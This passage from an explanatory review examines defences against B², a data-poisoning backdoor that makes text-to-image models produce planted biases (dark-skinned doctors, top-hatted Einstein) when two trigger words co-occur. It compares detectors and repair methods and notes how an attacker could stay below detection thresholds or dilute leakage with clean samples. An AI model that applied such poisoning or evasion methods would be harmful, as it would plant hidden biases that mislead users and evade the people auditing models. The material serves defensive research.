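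Testing the 1,000 words one at a time would cost $100 to $150, but this catches a backdoor only if the bias leaks into prompts with a single trigger word. At the leakage rates measured in October 2024, 20 pictures of a professor would include about 12 women, compared with 3 without the backdoor, which is hard to miss. Twenty pictures of a doctor would include about 7 with dark-skinned people instead of 3, which could be chance. Twenty pictures of a president would include about 4 yellow walls with or without the backdoor. Once a word looks suspicious, testing it with each of the other 999 words costs another $100 to $150. An attacker can make this search less useful by adding more clean samples, which reduce the leakage.

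All these comparisons need a baseline. Twelve women among 20 generated professors is suspicious only if the defender knows that the untampered model produces about 3. Someone who has downloaded a supposed copy of Stable Diffusion can compare the file's checksum with that of the official release, without generating any images. This doesn't help if the attacker openly offers the model as an improved version, because its checksum would differ anyway.

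A developer who holds the training data could instead search the captions for word pairs that have become much more common since an earlier crawl. In a crawl the size of LAION-400M, 400 poisoned samples would raise the number of captions with both "Einstein" and "writing" more than fivefold. The number with both "doctor" and "reading" would rise by only about half, which would be harder to notice. Neither 2024 version of the paper tests this kind of count.

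### Confirming a suspected pair

In the October 2024 version of their paper, Naseh and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic defender knows neither the trigger nor the bias, and leave that problem to future research. They offer a test for a defender who knows the trigger words. For the doctor and Einstein backdoors, they assembled 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun, and ran them through the backdoored model and the original. They then sorted the latent embeddings, the compressed form of each picture, into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and used t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions.

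If the backdoor changes the pictures, those from prompts with both words should gather in one cluster. The results give the distribution of these prompts:

| Backdoor | Model | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark-skinned doctor | Backdoored | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | Original | 42.6% | 58.7% |
| Einstein in a top hat | Backdoored | 16.9% | 53.8% |
| Einstein in a top hat | Original | 39.2% | 37.9% |

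The doctor figures differ in the expected direction, but with 100 prompts, the difference between 70.2% and 58.7% is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance.

The Einstein figures are hard to interpret. If each row shows how the prompts divide between the clusters, it should add up to 100%, but the rows add up to 70.7% and 77.1%. The figures also don't make sense as the share of each cluster that came from prompts with both words. Those prompts made up half of the total, so at least one cluster would have to reach 50%, and neither does for the original model.

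Even a clear clustering result would add little, because a defender who knows the trigger words can generate 20 pictures and look at them. With the doctor backdoor, about 16 would show a dark-skinned person, compared with about 4 from the original model. The pictures would also show what the bias is, which clustering doesn't.

### Detecting a bias nobody has listed

In their final abstract, Naseh and colleagues stress how hard it is to detect biased images without knowing the bias in advance. Open-set detectors try to do this without a fixed list of biases. D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024) built one called *OpenBias*. A language model proposes possible biases from a set of captions, the image model generates pictures from the same captions, and a question-answering model checks the pictures for each bias.

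Naseh and colleagues tried OpenBias on their attack for the final version of their paper. *AutoDebias* quotes them as finding that such detectors "struggle to reliably detect the injected bias", and attributes this to the assumption that biases follow natural patterns. The order of the steps probably matters too, because a language model that has only the caption "Einstein writing postcards" has little reason to propose checking for top hats.

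AutoDebias, the tool built against B², starts from the pictures instead. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a prompt with several pictures made from it and lists features that recur although the prompt doesn't mention them. For each feature it also suggests alternatives, such as "a young person" for "an elderly person". The tool keeps a feature a for a concept c only if it appears in at least three pictures and

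Count(c, a) / N − P_expected(a) > τ

Here N is the number of pictures, P_expected is the rate expected without a backdoor, and τ is a threshold. Someone has to choose P_expected, and *AutoDebias* doesn't explain how.

The detector's average accuracy was 91.6% with ten pictures per prompt, 78.6% with five, and 68.1% with three. It did worst on facial features, at 73.0% even with ten pictures. OpenBias averaged 31.1%, but only across general biases and headwear, because *AutoDebias* reports no score for it in the other three categories.

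These results come from favourable conditions. The test prompts, such as "A doctor reading a book", already contain both trigger words, although the abstract of *AutoDebias* claims detection "without prior knowledge of the specific attack vectors". The detector's instructions also include the statement that "the given images must contain biases". People selected test images that showed only the planted bias, and the tool took the highest score from a sliding window over them. According to the supplement, the detection test used only five of the 17 backdoors. The published set-up has no untampered model, so the 91.6% mainly measures how well the detector can name a bias known to be present.

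False alarms matter much more in a search for unknown triggers. If 1% of harmless pairs set off an alarm, a search through 499,500 pairs would produce about 5,000 false alarms. A vision-language model told to find a bias will probably name one for most prompts, so the false alarm rate depends almost entirely on the threshold for flagging a pair.

The two published accounts give different values for that threshold. The February 2026 version sets τ at 0.6, while the conference supplement uses 0.3 by default and reports much worse detection at 0.6, with an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 61.3% instead of 88.7%. The choice would affect which of the original B² backdoors are detected. On varied prompts, the doctor backdoor raised the bias rate by 63 percentage points, just enough to exceed 0.6 if the expected rate equals the original model's. The other five would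 go undetected at that threshold. At 0.3, only the old-age backdoor, with its rise of 25 points, would be missed. An attacker could stay under either threshold by accepting a lower bias rate.

### Detectors built for other backdoors

Several other tools look for backdoors in image models generally. None appears to have published results on B², so the judgments below about whether they would catch it are inferences from how they work.

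*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two detectors that need only prompts and the resulting images. The older one, UFID, varies the prompt and raises an alarm if the images stay very similar. This works against a backdoor that always returns the same image, but Li and colleagues found that it fails when a backdoor changes only part of the scene. UFID should therefore miss B², because the dark-skinned doctors in B²'s images differ from one another and appear in different rooms.

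Their own tool, BlackMirror, compares the objects in the prompt with those in the picture and flags anything extra or missing as suspicious. To rule out chance, it randomly deletes objects from the prompt that also appear in the picture, generates new pictures, and checks whether the suspicious object keeps appearing. The comparison would flag a top hat on Einstein as an extra object. But the next stage depends on the matching words being unrelated to the trigger. In B² they are the trigger, so deleting "Einstein" disables the backdoor.

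If the tool deletes "Einstein" from half of the new prompts, the hat would appear in only about 27% of the pictures, based on the rates measured in October 2024. That looks more like a harmless quirk than a stable backdoor. Biases in skin colour and age would be even harder to detect, because BlackMirror checks for manipulated objects, patches and styles. Li and colleagues' main comparison covers BadT2I, the attack by Struppek and colleagues, and three other attacks.

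Other detectors need access to the model's internals. *T2IShield*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. They found that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. *T2IShield* reports an F1 score of 88.9% on two attack scenarios. When Li and colleagues ran it on more attacks, its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 88.6% for a backdoor that returns a fixed image but only 11.1% for BadT2I's style backdoor. It may also do poorly against B², which likewise leaves most of the scene unchanged. "Doctor" and "reading" still control their usual parts of the picture, so their maps probably look normal.

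GrainPS, by Xu, Zhong and colleagues, checks whether the model's attention for an object word still matches the word's meaning. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats creates a mismatch, but under B² the word "doctor" still produces a doctor, so any mismatch is likely to be weak.

NaviT2I has a somewhat better chance. *Efficient Input-Level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025) describes it as measuring how much each token changes the network's activations early in generation, where triggers tend to cause large changes. In a backdoored model, adding "reading" to a prompt about a doctor changes the person's skin as well as the scene, which may cause some extra activation. But ordinary content words like "doctor" also cause large changes, so a large change from one of them isn't the clear warning it would be from an invisible character.

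*STEDiff* (Pan, 2026) presents a detector that uses characteristic patterns in a model's weights and across its time steps, with a detection rate of up to 99.8%. It might work on B² because a pattern in the weights doesn't depend on a strange trigger word. But B² uses ordinary fine-tuning, as do many harmless models on public platforms, so the detector would have to distinguish backdoored models from harmless ones fine-tuned the same way.

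### Removing a known bias

Concept erasure alters a model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Naseh and colleagues discuss it as a possible defence in both 2024 versions but don't test it, and they point out that the defender must know the bias first. Erasing top hats would do little harm, but erasing dark skin, old age or women would be far worse than the backdoor. For these biases, a defender needs to break the link between the trigger words and the feature without erasing the feature.

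*AutoDebias* provides a test of two editing methods on backdoors of this kind. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. Interpretable Diffusion adds learned directions that steer the model away from a feature. The comparison also includes a simple penalty on pictures that CLIP scores as similar to the bias. Three vision-language models judged how often the bias remained, averaged over the benchmark:

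| Judge | Backdoored | UCE | Interpretable Diffusion | CLIP penalty | AutoDebias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 88.4% | 58.9% | 63.1% | 24.9% | 11.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 86.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 28.4% | 20.4% |

UCE may do poorly because the model learned to draw the top hat from attacker-made captions that didn't include the words "top hat". Editing how the model responds to those words doesn't necessarily stop it from drawing the hat.

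AutoDebias trains on the pictures themselves. It generates pictures from the suspicious prompts and has a version of CLIP score each one against the bias and its alternatives. The loss is

−Σ wᵢ [tᵢ log σ(sᵢ) + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − σ(sᵢ))]

where sᵢ is the score for feature i, wᵢ its weight, and σ a function that turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The target tᵢ is 0 for the bias and 1 for an alternative, so the loss falls when a bald president grows hair. Every third training step uses this loss. The remaining steps are ordinary training on captioned web pictures, which helps preserve image quality. The whole repair takes 500 steps.

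The repair clearly weakens the backdoors, but the abstract's phrase "negligible levels" is wrong. By Gemini's count, which the supplement also uses, the bias remains in an average of 20.4% of pictures. The results vary widely between features. Gemini found no top hats after the repair, but it found cowboy hats in 49.0% of the pictures, blue eyes in 46.7% and the planted skin colour in 43.3%. With the threshold at 0.6, the average rises to 62.1%, because the tool can't remove a bias it hasn't detected.

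The models used as judges also disree sharply. For the race backdoor after UCE, Qwen and LLaMA classified 95.0% and 96.7% of pictures as showing the bias, while Gemini classified only 1.7% that way, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. Human evaluators also favoured AutoDebias over the other methods, so its lead is probably real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

A lower rate isn't always better for features that ordinary people have. *AutoDebias* defines bias as the difference from a desired rate, but trains and scores the models as if that rate were zero. After the repair, the three judges put the gender bias at 8% to 10%. If this refers to the backdoor that makes working nurses female, about nine in ten nurses in the images are now men, so the repair has replaced one bias with another.

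A defender can use refine-tuning, which means training the backdoored model further on clean data, without knowing the bias. Naseh and colleagues tried it on the doctor and Einstein backdoors with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 clean samples. More samples lowered the bias rate further, but even 50,000 didn't reduce it to the original model's level, which they take as a sign of the backdoor's resilience.

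The choice of clean data may explain much of that resilience. Naseh and colleagues used the Midjourney collection for large-scale clean training. The two trigger words almost never occur together in that collection, so the clean samples would do little to change what the model had learned about the pair.

A defender who knows the trigger words could fine-tune the model again on a few hundred varied pictures of doctors reading, made with an untampered generator. At the attacker's prices, 400 such pictures would cost $10 to $15. The defender wouldn't need to know what the bias was, provided that the generator didn't share it. Naseh and colleagues didn't try this, so we don't know how well it would work.
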